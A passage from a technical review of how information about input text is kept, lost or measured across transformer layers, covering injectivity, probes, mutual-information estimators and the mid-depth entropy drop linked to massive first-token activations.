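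*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token vectors of two different sequences grow arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. For example, suppose that a head averages over a text made of one 0 followed by n ones. The average is n/(n+1), and adding another 1 changes it by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). At n = 1,000 the change is about one part in a million, which common 16-bit number formats cannot represent for values close to 1, so the head's output is the same for both texts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects this effect to a more general tendency of transformers to mix information too much as texts get longer and models get deeper.

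Nikolaou and colleagues saw no such convergence in GPT-2, where the smallest distance levelled off as prompts got longer. But they sampled ordinary prompts, while the 2024 proof uses sequences that are especially hard to tell apart. Von Strauss found that the most similar pairs did become harder to separate in longer contexts.

The proof that training preserves injectivity also applies only to an idealized version of training. Von Strauss excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice, because they can break the argument. Injectivity in real language models is therefore well supported but not proven.

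### Information that a decoder can use

Even where injectivity holds exactly, it guarantees only that the vectors differ, not that the difference is large or easy for a decoder to read. For example, suppose one coordinate stores a bit as +1 or −1, and a probe reads it with random noise of about 0.1. The probe gets almost the full bit. If a layer then shrinks the values to +0.01 and −0.01, the probe gets only about 0.007 bits. A later layer can multiply the values by 100 and bring the reading back to almost 1 bit.

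In this example, the measured information disappears and returns, although the stream never lost any information and attention played no part. The data processing inequality allows this because it does not limit how easy information is to use. Usable information can therefore fall and recover even for a whole layer. Injectivity rules out a loss of information, but it does not rule out the abstraction-and-return view if that view is about usable information.

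*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of information can differ. Badger accepts that language models almost always give different texts different vectors, but he calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing. He sets that limit at about 96 hours on an older type of graphics processor. He trained small transformers, froze them, then trained a decoder to reproduce 512 tokens of text from the last token's final vector.

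| Frozen transformer | Tokens the decoder recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.7% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 5.0% |
| Trained to reproduce its input | 33.5% |

Next-token training barely improved on random weights. The third row shows that the method can recover text when the model stores it in a readable form, so a weak decoder does not fully explain the low figures. But the task was to read 512 tokens from a single vector of 512 coordinates, so the result is about memory for a long passage. The vector at a given position could fail this test and still perfectly identify the token at that position.

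Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is right for exact vectors, but a failed probe can still be informative, because later layers are also limited in what they can decode. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) assumes injectivity and examines how the recoverable signal is arranged relative to the directions that affect the model's prediction.

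### What addition preserves

Adding an update f(h) to the stream h can preserve more than the information the layer ignores. If f(h) and f(h′) are closer together than h and h′ for every pair of different vectors, the layer can't merge any two of them. For example, if h and h′ are a distance of 1 apart, their updates differ by less than 1, so adding the updates can't close the gap.

Trained layers do not have to satisfy this condition. In the extreme case, f(h) = −h sends every vector to zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in trained models, but these do not prove that any layer erases information completely.

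An informal experiment with toy transformers suggests that a narrower stream does not force a model to delete information it no longer needs, even though there is less room for it. The models learned to predict sequences produced by a process with a hidden state. A random "coin" affected that state for part of the sequence and then stopped mattering, but the streams kept its value long afterwards. Deleting the coin's direction hurt the predictions while the coin still mattered, but not afterwards.

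Narrowing the stream alone did not make the models lose information about the coin. The experimenter suggests that attention could retrieve it again from the context, but did not test this. When the sequences contained many coins, the narrower models began to lose information about some, starting with the oldest. Models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but they show that a network can learn to predict well without discarding irrelevant information, contrary to what one would expect from the compression view.

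### What survives to the output

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that even a model's next-token probabilities identify the prompt, with the same caveat about finite precision. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the prompt someone can recover in practice from these probabilities, or from the logits, the scores used to compute them.

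In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a scene of simple objects and asked a question about it, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes, mostly linear, to predict other facts about the scene from either the residual stream at the first answer token or the highest logits there. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

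| What the probe could read | Colour of the object in question | Size of the object in question | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top logits, 2 per model layer | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Top logits, 15 per model layer | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", reveal little about the scene. With two logits from each layer, roughly 70 to 80 in total, the colour is as readable as it was in the stream. Some questions mentioned the colour, so part of this information could come from the wording, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict attributes that the question had not mentioned. With only the 20 highest logits, which many commercial services make visible, the colour probe was still right 48% of the time.

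Probes usually worked best on an intermediate layer, but they typically worked about as well on the last one. So usable information about these facts did not fall much near the output, and most of the narrowing came from looking at only a few logits. The probes did not test token identity, so the results do not show whether the stream loses and regains information about a text's wording.

### Noise inside the network

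Building noise into the network is one way to avoid the determinism problem, and Goldfeld and colleagues had used it earlier. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this for a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of tokens. Each of the model's 36 attention heads normally adds a precise vector to a patch's stream. In Murphy's version, a small network converts that vector into the mean μ and spread σ of a normal distribution, draws a random sample from it, and converts the sample back into an update for the stream.

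Training penalises each message according to how far its distribution is from a standard normal one. In one dimension the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A message with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and has a penalty of zero. A message with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The average penalty is an upper limit on the information the message carries about the original update. A weight β on the penalty controls how much information the heads exchange.

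Murphy trained a series of models on photographs in 100 categories. Accuracy was 69.2% without attention and 78.2% for the ordinary model. About 1 nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and about 1 nat per patch added roughly 2 more. At the highest β, only one head remained active, and it seemed to mark patches that resemble other parts of the image. The more copies of a patch Murphy pasted elsewhere in the image, the more the head's message changed. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, an ICML 2026 abstract that appears to describe the same work, adds results for self-supervised learning.

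The cost also limits how much information a patch can regain. A message cannot add more information about anything than it carries in total, so a patch's information can rise at each layer by at most the average cost of the messages it receives there. But only the attention updates are noisy, not the patch's own stream, so the method does not measure whether a patch loses information about itself from layer to layer.

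### A test that could settle the question

To test this, researchers could train a left-to-right language model with noise added to the whole residual stream. The noise would have to grow with the size of the vectors, since otherwise the model could learn larger vectors that reduce the noise's effect. Researchers could then estimate, at each layer, how much information about xₜ is in hₜ alone and how much is in hₜ together with the streams at earlier positions.

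The second quantity cannot rise with depth, as long as it includes the earlier positions' streams at every layer. If it stays level while the first dips and recovers, other positions supplied what hₜ lacked, as in the XOR example. If it falls, the model has lost information about the token, and later layers can recover only what can be guessed from the context.

To help identify the cause, researchers could block the attention updates to position t in the layers where the recovery occurs. If the recovery disappears, it depends on other positions. If it remains, the stream already held the information and the later layers only made it easier to read. This test also works on existing models without noise, but there it can only explain a recovery of usable information. In a masked model, researchers would also have to look for copies of the token at other positions, because the model could use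 them to restore the token after position t had erased it.

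## What the estimators used on language models measure

Nearly every published information curve for a transformer comes from an ordinary deterministic model, where the exact vector at a position almost certainly identifies the text up to that point. Researchers therefore replace the vectors with something coarser to get a curve that changes, such as a cluster number, a table of similarities, a learned code or a probe's predictions. The reason the curve falls depends on which replacement they use.

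Most of these replacements can only underestimate the information. If a fixed rule computes a label C from a vector T, the data processing inequality gives I(X;C) ≤ I(X;T). Given enough data, a high estimate of I(X;C) therefore shows that T holds the information, but a low one may only mean that the information was lost in computing C from T. The matrix-based estimate lacks this guarantee because it is not a Shannon mutual information.

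### Clustering

The k-means algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. Voita and colleagues used the resulting cluster number C in place of the vector. The estimate comes from counting how often each token x falls into each cluster c:

I(X;C) = Σ p(x,c) log₂ [p(x,c) / (p(x) p(c))]

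The estimate falls when different tokens share clusters. This can happen without any loss of information, because k-means divides the vectors where the distances between them are largest. Suppose *is* and *was* each occur in statements and in questions, and their vectors form four tight groups at the corners of a rectangle. In an early layer, the two words are 10 units apart and the two sentence types are 1 unit apart. In a later layer, these distances are reversed.

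| Layer | Information about the word, 2 clusters | Information about the word, 4 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Later | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With two clusters, the model seems to lose information about the word, but with four no loss appears. Voita and colleagues used an average of ten clusters per token, so the same apparent loss could occur for a token whose contexts form many more than ten groups.

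Adding clusters creates a different problem, because counts from a small sample show patterns that are not there. If someone tosses two independent fair coins twice, there is a one-in-four chance that both coins change between tosses, and the formula then reports 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. For large samples, the excess is about

(Kₓ − 1)(K꜀ − 1) / (2N ln 2)

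where Kₓ is the number of tokens, K꜀ the number of clusters and N the sample size. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give this expression for their own estimates but print it with a minus sign, which would make the bias downward. With 1,000 tokens, 10,000 clusters and 5 million vectors, it comes to about 1.4 bits. That is only a rough guide, since there are more combinations of token and cluster than vectors, and most tokens probably occupy few clusters. The excess should be larger in layers where tokens spread over many clusters, so it could hide part of a real fall.

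### Soft entropy

Conklin and colleagues considered binning and clustering too demanding in memory for large models. Their soft-entropy estimator scales each vector z to length 1, giving z̄, and compares it with n directions w₁, …, wₙ drawn at random. A softmax turns the cosines into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ(z) = exp(z̄·wᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(z̄·wⱼ/ε)

The temperature ε controls how sharply a vector's share concentrates on the directions nearest to it. Averaging the shares over all vectors in a layer gives one distribution, whose entropy H(Z) measures how widely the vectors spread. Averaging over the vectors of one token gives H(Z|X=x). The estimated input information is the first entropy minus the average of the second, all divided by log n:

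I(X;Z) = [H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z|X=x)] / log n

Before this division, the result is the true mutual information between the token and a direction picked at random according to the shares. It falls if the vectors as a whole occupy a narrower range of directions, or if each token's vectors spread out and overlap with other tokens' vectors.

The temperature sets the resolution. Suppose that two equally common tokens have vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions, so that the vector always identifies the token. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a random direction is typically only about 1/64, or 0.016. With a very large number of random directions, the estimates before dividing by log n are roughly these:

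| Temperature ε | Estimated information about the token |
|---|---|
| 0.156 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.0156 | 0.49 bits |
| 0.0052 | 0.99 bits |

Conklin and colleagues calibrate the temperature to compare models with different numbers of dimensions. This makes the comparison fairer, but each calibrated temperature still sets a single resolution, and differences between vectors that are finer than this resolution barely affect the estimate.

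Scaling the vectors to length 1 can also make the estimate fall. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to two tokens' streams, at right angles to the difference between them and ten times as long as either stream vector. A later layer could subtract it, so no information is lost. But the two streams now point in almost the same direction, and at the lowest temperature in the table the estimate drops from 0.99 bits to 0.06. If two tokens differed only in the length of their vectors, the estimate would be zero from the start. Length may affect the model's computation less than direction does, because transformers usually rescale the stream before using it, but length still affects how far a later update can turn the vector.

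Dividing by log n also makes values depend on n, the number of random directions. One bit becomes 0.15 with 100 directions and 0.075 with 10,000. Researchers therefore need to know n to convert a value into bits, and they cannot directly compare values computed with different n.

### Matrix-based mutual information

Chang and colleagues estimated output information without assigning the vectors to any categories. They scale the N vectors of a layer to length 1 and fill a matrix with the similarity of every pair:

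Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / 2σ²) / N

The kernel width σ determines how quickly similarity declines with distance. The matrix's eigenvalues λ add up to 1, so they have an entropy, −Σ λ log λ. If all the vectors are the same, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is zero. The more the vectors differ, the more evenly the eigenvalues spread and the higher the entropy. A second matrix records the similarities among the embeddings of the correct next tokens. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and rescaling gives a joint matrix, and the estimate is

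I(U;V) = H(G_U) + H(G_V) − H(G_UV)

Chang and colleagues set σ to 1 and used between 50 and 100 test examples for each estimate. At this width, two vectors at right angles still have a similarity of 0.37, and even opposite vectors have 0.14. To see what follows, take 100 examples, half with the answer *yes* and half with *no*, and let the embeddings of the two answers be at right angles:

| Arrangement of the 100 hidden vectors | Matrix-based estimate |
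|---|---|
| Two identical groups, one for each answer, 90° apart | 0.81 bits |
| The same two groups, 26° apart | 0.26 bits |
| All 100 vectors at right angles to one another, answers assigned at random | 0.60 bits |

In all three rows, the exact vector determines the answer, so the mutual information within the sample is 1 bit. Moving the two groups closer together lowers the estimate by two thirds, although a decoder could still separate them perfectly. In the last row, the answers are unrelated to how the vectors are arranged, so a decoder could learn nothing that applied to new examples. Yet the estimate is more than twice as high as in the second row.

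This affects how to interpret the fall that Chang and colleagues report at GPT-2 Small's last layer in the arithmetic task. The model is perfectly accurate on the familiar modulus, so the layer cannot have lost output information for those sequences.

The unfamiliar moduli are less clear, because the model often got them wrong. Fano's inequality gives a limit here. If a guess is wrong a fraction e of the time and there are M possible answers, the remaining uncertainty is at most

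h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Over the whole test set, accuracy went from 71.65% at layer 11 to 70.45% at layer 12. With 25 possible answers, the remaining uncertainty is then at most 2.16 bits at layer 11 and 2.23 bits at layer 12. The amount of information that the accuracy guarantees therefore fell by only 0.07 bits.

For unfamiliar moduli, layer 12 may still have discarded information that layer 11 held but that layer 11's readout could not extract. Training a separate decoder on each layer would test this. The fall in the estimate is poor evidence of such a loss, because a change in angles could also cause it.

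Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other kernels. These kernels measure the similarity of the same vectors in other ways, so all three could respond to the same change in geometry. Chang and colleagues also found that the estimate rose in the last layers when they fine-tuned Llama for too long on a question-answering task. They attribute both this rise and the fall in normally trained models to memorisation. Memorisation may well occur in both cases, but the estimate does not show it, because it rose in one case and fell in the other.

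### Learned codes

To study how far ahead a model plans, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues needed to summarise many layers and positions at once, so they used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder. An encoder turns a set of residual-stream vectors into one short vector, which is replaced by the nearest entry in a small codebook. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vectors from that entry, whose number serves as the code. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the vectors accurately, with extra loss terms that push the codebook entries apart and keep the encoder from using only a few of them. The researchers then count how often codes from different parts of the model occur together and apply the same formula as for clusters.

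The estimate falls when two sets of codes stop varying together. Because the encoder learns to minimise squared error, the codes mainly capture whatever changes the vectors most, whether or not it matters for prediction. In one path-finding task, each code was one of 256 and stood for about 591,000 numbers on average. The rebuilt vectors were off by 75% of the originals' length, which left 56% of the squared length unexplained, so the codes could easily miss a small feature that decides the next token. For single last-layer vectors in a simpler grammar task, the error was 21%.

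The size of the codebook also caps the estimate. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used 64 codes for a single vector, which can carry at most 6 bits. They therefore make no claims about absolute amounts of information and divide every estimate by the largest one in the same experiment.

They checked their method against known values, which few studies of language models do. They generated pairs (A, B) in which A was one of 1,024 equally likely labels, and B was the same label with a chosen probability and otherwise a random different one. At a probability of one half, for example, the pair shares 4 bits. They represented each label by internal vectors from a trained model and ran the whole procedure. For every codebook size, the estimates put the different probabilities in the right order, and they came closer to the true values as the codebook grew. The order stayed correct even when each label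 stood for 16 unrelated texts. These tests support comparisons within one experiment, but they involve at most 16,384 different inputs on each side, so they are weaker evidence about natural text, where nearly every input is new.

Estimates based on the codes change with depth differently from the matrix-based estimate. In an eight-layer model trained on web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each layer's positions into blocks of 16. They measured how much information each block's code contained about the code of the model's "decision state", the last-layer vector from which it predicts the next token. The values were highest in the last layers and for the most recent block.

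For the immediate next token, the setup partly guarantees this result, because the most recent block in the last layer contains the decision state itself, and no other part of the model can contain more information about a vector than the vector does. When the target was one token further ahead, the block no longer contained the decision state, but the last layers still had the highest values. That is better evidence that predictive information does not drop near the output. However, the target is the model's own later state, while Chang and colleagues used the correct token, so the two curves could differ even with a perfect estimator.

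### Binary codes and rising entropy

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, report an entropy estimate that rises with depth. Their autoencoder converts each vector into four times as many bits as the vector has coordinates, and learns to reconstruct the vector from those bits. During training, they penalise the entropy of the bits and any correlation between pairs of bits. They then estimate the entropy of the whole layer by adding up the entropies of the individual bits.

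On artificial vectors built from r independent random bits, the method recovered the correct r. Without the two penalties, it gave values that were clearly too high. Cho and colleagues then took 262,144 texts and trained autoencoders on Llama 3.2-1B, with a separate one for each token position in each layer they examined. They used 11 positions, from the first token to the 1,024th. Entropy grew with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later.

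Whether rising entropy contradicts the claim that information about the input shrinks with depth depends on what counts as the input. The preceding text determines the vector, and the vector determines its code, so the code's true entropy equals its mutual information with the whole text. Entropy could therefore rise because attention brings in more context, even while information about the current token falls.

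The estimate can also be too high. The entropies of separate bits add up to their joint entropy only if the bits are independent, and removing correlations between pairs does not guarantee independence. For example, two independent fair bits and their XOR have no correlation between any pair, so there is nothing to penalise. Their separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third. The joint entropy measured in a sample of 262,144 texts can be at most 18 bits, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144, so any larger estimate depends on the assumption of independence.

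Cho and colleagues found the opposite trend when they put worked examples in the prompt. Adding more examples of sentiment classification before the question made the prompt longer but lowered the entropy at the last token. They suggest that the examples suppress information the task does not need. The entropy could also fall simply because such prompts lead to a more uniform state at the point where the answer is due. Measuring information about the question itself would help separate these explanations.

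Some curves labelled "mutual information" compare successive states of the residual stream with each other, not with the input. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured how well each coordinate of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream predicted the same coordinate one step later, using smoothed distributions from 1,000 text samples. This measure fell sharply in the early layers. Information can pass from one coordinate to another without loss, so the fall does not show that the stream lost information about the text. The correlation between successive steps rose with depth over the whole model. For normally distributed values, mutual information increases with correlation, so the early fall may partly reflect the shape of the distributions or the way the researchers estimated them.

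### Probes

A probe measures usable information, which is the improvement in prediction that a class of decoders gains from seeing the vector:

usable information = (lowest loss without the vector) − (lowest loss with the vector)

If the loss is the average number of bits a probe needs to specify the correct token, subtracting it from the tokens' entropy gives a lower bound on the information the vectors hold about the token. For example, if the tokens have an entropy of 10 bits and the probe needs 3 bits on average for examples outside its training data, the vectors hold at least 7 bits about the token, apart from sampling error. The estimate falls if the information disappears, if it becomes harder to read, or if the probe has too little training data.

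Ustaomeroglu and colleagues criticise probes because their scores depend on the target. In their example, X is any variable, one target is always zero, and another copies X half the time and is zero otherwise. A probe predicts the constant target perfectly and makes many errors on the other, although X carries no information about the constant target. This is a good reason not to compare raw accuracies, but it is not an objection to usable information as defined above. The constant target scores zero on that measure, because no probe can improve on a guess that is already perfect.

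Their other objection is that, with squared error as the loss, usable information depends on the target's units. Multiplying a numerical target by 10 multiplies the usable information by 100, although the relation between the variables has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of variance explained. The problem does not arise when the target is a token and the loss is in bits, as would be the case in most tests of the abstraction-and-return view.

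### Controls from image networks

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. A convolutional layer processes its input in small patches, and the score was the fraction of the variance in these patches that the decoder recovered. In seven of the networks, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel.

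Most of this fall, which could be mistaken for learned compression, did not depend on the weights the layers had learned. Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the measurement after replacing each layer's weights with random ones while keeping its inputs the same. Across the nine networks and four more trained on smaller images, the average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.10 to +0.04. The number of dimensions needed to describe a layer's input, relative to the width of its output, was a better predictor. In one network, for example, four layers had the same shape, but the score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 at the second, whose input needed about half as many dimensions.

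The difference from random weights can also be small because training changed the layers in ways that nearly cancel out. This happened in ResNet50, where the average difference was −0.003. When Spiridonov and colleagues copied only the directions of the trained weights onto random ones, the score rose by 0.035. Copying only the relative strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021, and matching how often each neuron was active lowered it by 0.022.

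They also tested whether stronger decoders would change the result, and two of their checks failed. They had required that quadrupling the width of an already enlarged decoder add less than 0.01 to the score in at least 80% of cases, but this held in only 63%. They had also required scores below 0.1 on shuffled targets in at least 90% of cases, but this held in only 58%. The scores are therefore lower limits in layers that really narrow their input. The comparison with random weights was more stable, keeping the same sign in 18 of 20 cases when they moved from the linear decoder to the widest one.

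Finally, they compared the score with exact information on tiny black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values. They added noise to the encoded patches so that information could be lost. The table shows how well each decoder's score matched the exact values:

| Decoder | Rank correlation with exact information | Correct ordering of task-trained and random encoders |
|---|---|---|
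| Linear | 0.85 | 67.8% |
| Linear plus a small network | 0.90 | 76.6% |
| Optimal | 0.97 | 90.1% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to studies of trained models. A linear decoder misjudged almost a third of the comparisons between an encoder trained for a task and a random one, although it looks fairly reliable across all encoders. Even an optimal decoder can disagree with mutual information, because explained variance favours the directions in which the input varies most. In a further test with normally distributed patches, the two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons.

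### Checks for a residual-stream curve

A curve of input information across a transformer's layers should come with the same curve for an untrained model of the same architecture. An untrained model also mixes positions and adds updates to the residual stream, so some of the curve's shape may be present before training. Only the difference between the two curves can be due to training, and training may cause opposing changes that cancel, leaving a difference near zero.

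The researchers should also shuffle the labels, assigning the tokens to the vectors at random, and repeat the estimate. Shuffling keeps the token frequencies and the arrangement of the vectors but removes the relation between tokens and vectors. The new estimate should be close to zero, and whatever remains is bias. In the example of 100 vectors at right angles, the shuffled estimate would be the same 0.60 bits as the original, so the original estimate would be entirely bias. The researchers should do this at every layer, since the bias changes with the arrangement of the vectors.

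Researchers need to vary the resolution as well as the sample size. More clusters, a lower temperature or a narrower kernel would make the resolution finer. In a deterministic model, a fall in information about the current token should eventually disappear as the resolution becomes finer, so the informative result is the range of resolutions over which the fall persists. Researchers could find which part of that range matters to the model by adding noise of different sizes to the stream and seeing when the predictions begin to change. A fall that appears only at resolutions much coarser than the smallest noise that changes the predictions is weak evidence about what later layers can use.

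A second estimator helps most if it does not depend on the same distances between vectors as the first. The nearest-neighbour test that Voita and colleagues ran alongside their clusters produced almost the same curves, but both methods depend on which vectors lie close together. A probe that predicts the token, scored in bits on new text, would be a more independent check. If the cluster-based estimate fell from 8 bits to 4 while the probe still recovered 8, the vectors would have kept the information and only their grouping would have changed.

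## Is the mid-depth entropy drop a sign of abstraction?

In many left-to-right language models, the token vectors of a text concentrate in a few directions in the middle layers and spread out again near the output. Matrix entropy, which measures this spread, falls and then recovers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, interpreted the fall as an information bottleneck, where the model filters out detail and keeps meaning. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, then traced the fall to a single token, usually the first, whose vector is so long that it outweighs all the others. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who wrote the 2017 study with Tishby, co-wrote both papers.

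### Matrix entropy

To calculate matrix entropy, stack the vectors of a prompt's tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix Z. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far the rows together extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Squaring them and dividing by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and matrix entropy is the entropy of these shares:

H(Z) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

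The squared singular values add up to the sum of the rows' squared lengths, so each one divided by that sum is the fraction of the total squared length that lies along one direction. For 100 tokens, the entropy of these fractions ranges from 0, when all the rows lie on one line through the origin, to log 100, when the rows are perpendicular and equally long.

Chang and colleagues also took the entropy of eigenvalues, but they first scaled every vector to length 1. Skean and colleagues divide only by the total, so a vector twice as long as another counts four times as much. The mid-depth drop is in what they call prompt entropy, where the rows are the tokens of one prompt. They call it dataset entropy when each row is the average vector of a different prompt.

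### The case for a bottleneck

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text in three kinds of model. Entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a left-to-right transformer, but stayed high in BERT, which processes text in both directions. Mamba, which carries a running state through the text and has no attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. As Pythia-410M trained, entropy kept falling in its middle layers, while its earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

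Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective. BERT sees all tokens at once, so in their view it has less need to discard anything. A left-to-right model has to predict each token from the earlier ones, and they suggest that this leads it to filter out details in the middle layers and then expand the features it needs. Their results on image models give this explanation some support. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in order, had the same entropy valley, and its middle layers gave the best accuracy. In four image models with other objectives, accuracy kept improving towards the final layers.

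The paper's main practical result comes from 32 tasks in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests a model's vectors on uses such as classifying messages, grouping articles by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. We would expect this if the middle layers drop irrelevant detail and keep the meaning.

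They also found that the middle layers respond to redundancy in the text. When they replaced some tokens with repeats of others from the same prompt, mid-depth entropy fell sharply. When they used random tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, entropy rose, mostly in the first few layers.

However, intermediate layers also outperformed the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable entropy drop. A layer can therefore do better than the last one without being a bottleneck in this sense. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, prompt entropy was related to task scores, but less strongly than some other measures, including how stable the vectors remained when the researchers added typos to the text.

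### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues start from massive activations, which are coordinates of the residual stream that reach a thousand to a million times their typical size. They occur at only a few positions, most often the first, where many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token. The special token is not essential, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

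The theorem in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows what such a vector does to the matrix. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, R the sum of the squared lengths of the other vectors xᵢ, and θᵢ the angle between xᵢ and x₀. The alignment α is the average of cos²θᵢ, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if they all lie along it. Then

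σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any one direction. Along the direction of x₀, the first token contributes M and the others together contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

The total squared length is M + R, so the top direction's share is at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1), where c = M/R. The entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. If the rows span r directions in all, this gives

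H(Z) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

As the first vector grows, c increases, p approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0, whatever the other tokens do.

For example, a set could contain 99 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 and a 100th vector, of any length, perpendicular to them all. The table gives the matrix entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) for different lengths of the 100th vector.

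| Length of the added vector | Its share of the squared length | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 nats |
| 10 | 50% | 2.98 nats |
| 100 | 99% | 0.10 nats |
| No added vector | – | 4.60 nats |

At length 100, the entropy is about 0.10 nats. Deleting the long vector raises it to 4.60, although the other 99 vectors never changed.

The long vector also hides changes in the others. Suppose that all 99 became identical, still perpendicular to the long one. The entropy would fall from 4.60 nats to 0 without the long vector, but only from 0.10 to 0.06 with it. The second fall is small in absolute terms but is nearly half the initial entropy, so the effect of repeated tokens doesn't rule out a dominant vector. The middle layers may respond to repetition while one token accounts for nearly all of the mid-depth drop.

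### The drop in trained models

The theorem applies to any matrix, but it doesn't establish whether one token dominates in trained models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by running 7,500 school mathematics problems through six left-to-right models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. The first token's norm, or length, jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and entropy fell at the same point. They found the same pattern with code, web text and harder mathematics, and in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

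The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm and in entropy was −0.9 ± 0.18 (standard deviation across models). This shows that the jump in norm and the drop in entropy coincide, not that the two curves match throughout. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token already had a very large norm in almost every layer, which left little change to correlate.

A closer test is whether the norm alone predicts the size of the drop. In Pythia-410M's middle layers, the entropy bound, averaged over 100 texts, nearly matched the measured entropy. The jump also came at layer 5 whatever the prompt. If the drop came from filtering out irrelevant detail, we might expect it to depend more on the text.

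Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's norm then stayed at most about twice that of the other tokens, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the first token's large norm in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the entropy drop, and removing all of them eliminated it.

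The remaining 0.4 to 0.5 is hard to interpret because its unit is unclear. If the unit is bits, the other tokens are strongly concentrated too, because an entropy of 0.5 bits requires at least 89% of the squared length to lie along one direction. But the paper also describes the entropy in its main plots as normalised, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the same value would be about half the maximum. The experiment shows that the long vector causes the fall from about 0.5 to 0.02 in this model, but not how widely the other vectors are spread.

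### A long vector with no information

The first position of a left-to-right model can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same special token, that position has the same vector in every prompt at any given layer. The vector therefore carries zero bits of information about the text, however large its norm. Removing it from the matrix can raise the entropy from almost nothing to nearly the maximum without changing the layer's information about the input. An entropy drop caused by this vector is geometric compression, and is not evidence that the layer has discarded information about the input.

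Prompt entropy would be a poor measure of information even without the long vector. It measures how the tokens of one text differ from each other, while mutual information depends on how the vectors differ between texts. If a layer wrote the same summary vector at every position, prompt entropy would be 0, but the vector could still identify the text exactly. Skean and colleagues prove that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the representation, but they mean Shannon entropy, which they call analogous to dataset entropy, so their theorem does not show that a drop in prompt entropy implies a loss of information.

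Two of their other findings fit the long-vector explanation. The entropy drop was strong after each addition to the residual stream but mild in the attention and MLP outputs before they were added, which makes sense if an early layer writes the long vector once and later layers leave it there. The contrast they found between BERT and Pythia may also have a simpler cause. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* points out that attention applies the same linear transformation to the first token in every prompt, because that token can attend only to itself. BERT's first token attends to the whole text. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only left-to-right models, so this explanation remains a conjecture for BERT.

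### Mix, compress, refine

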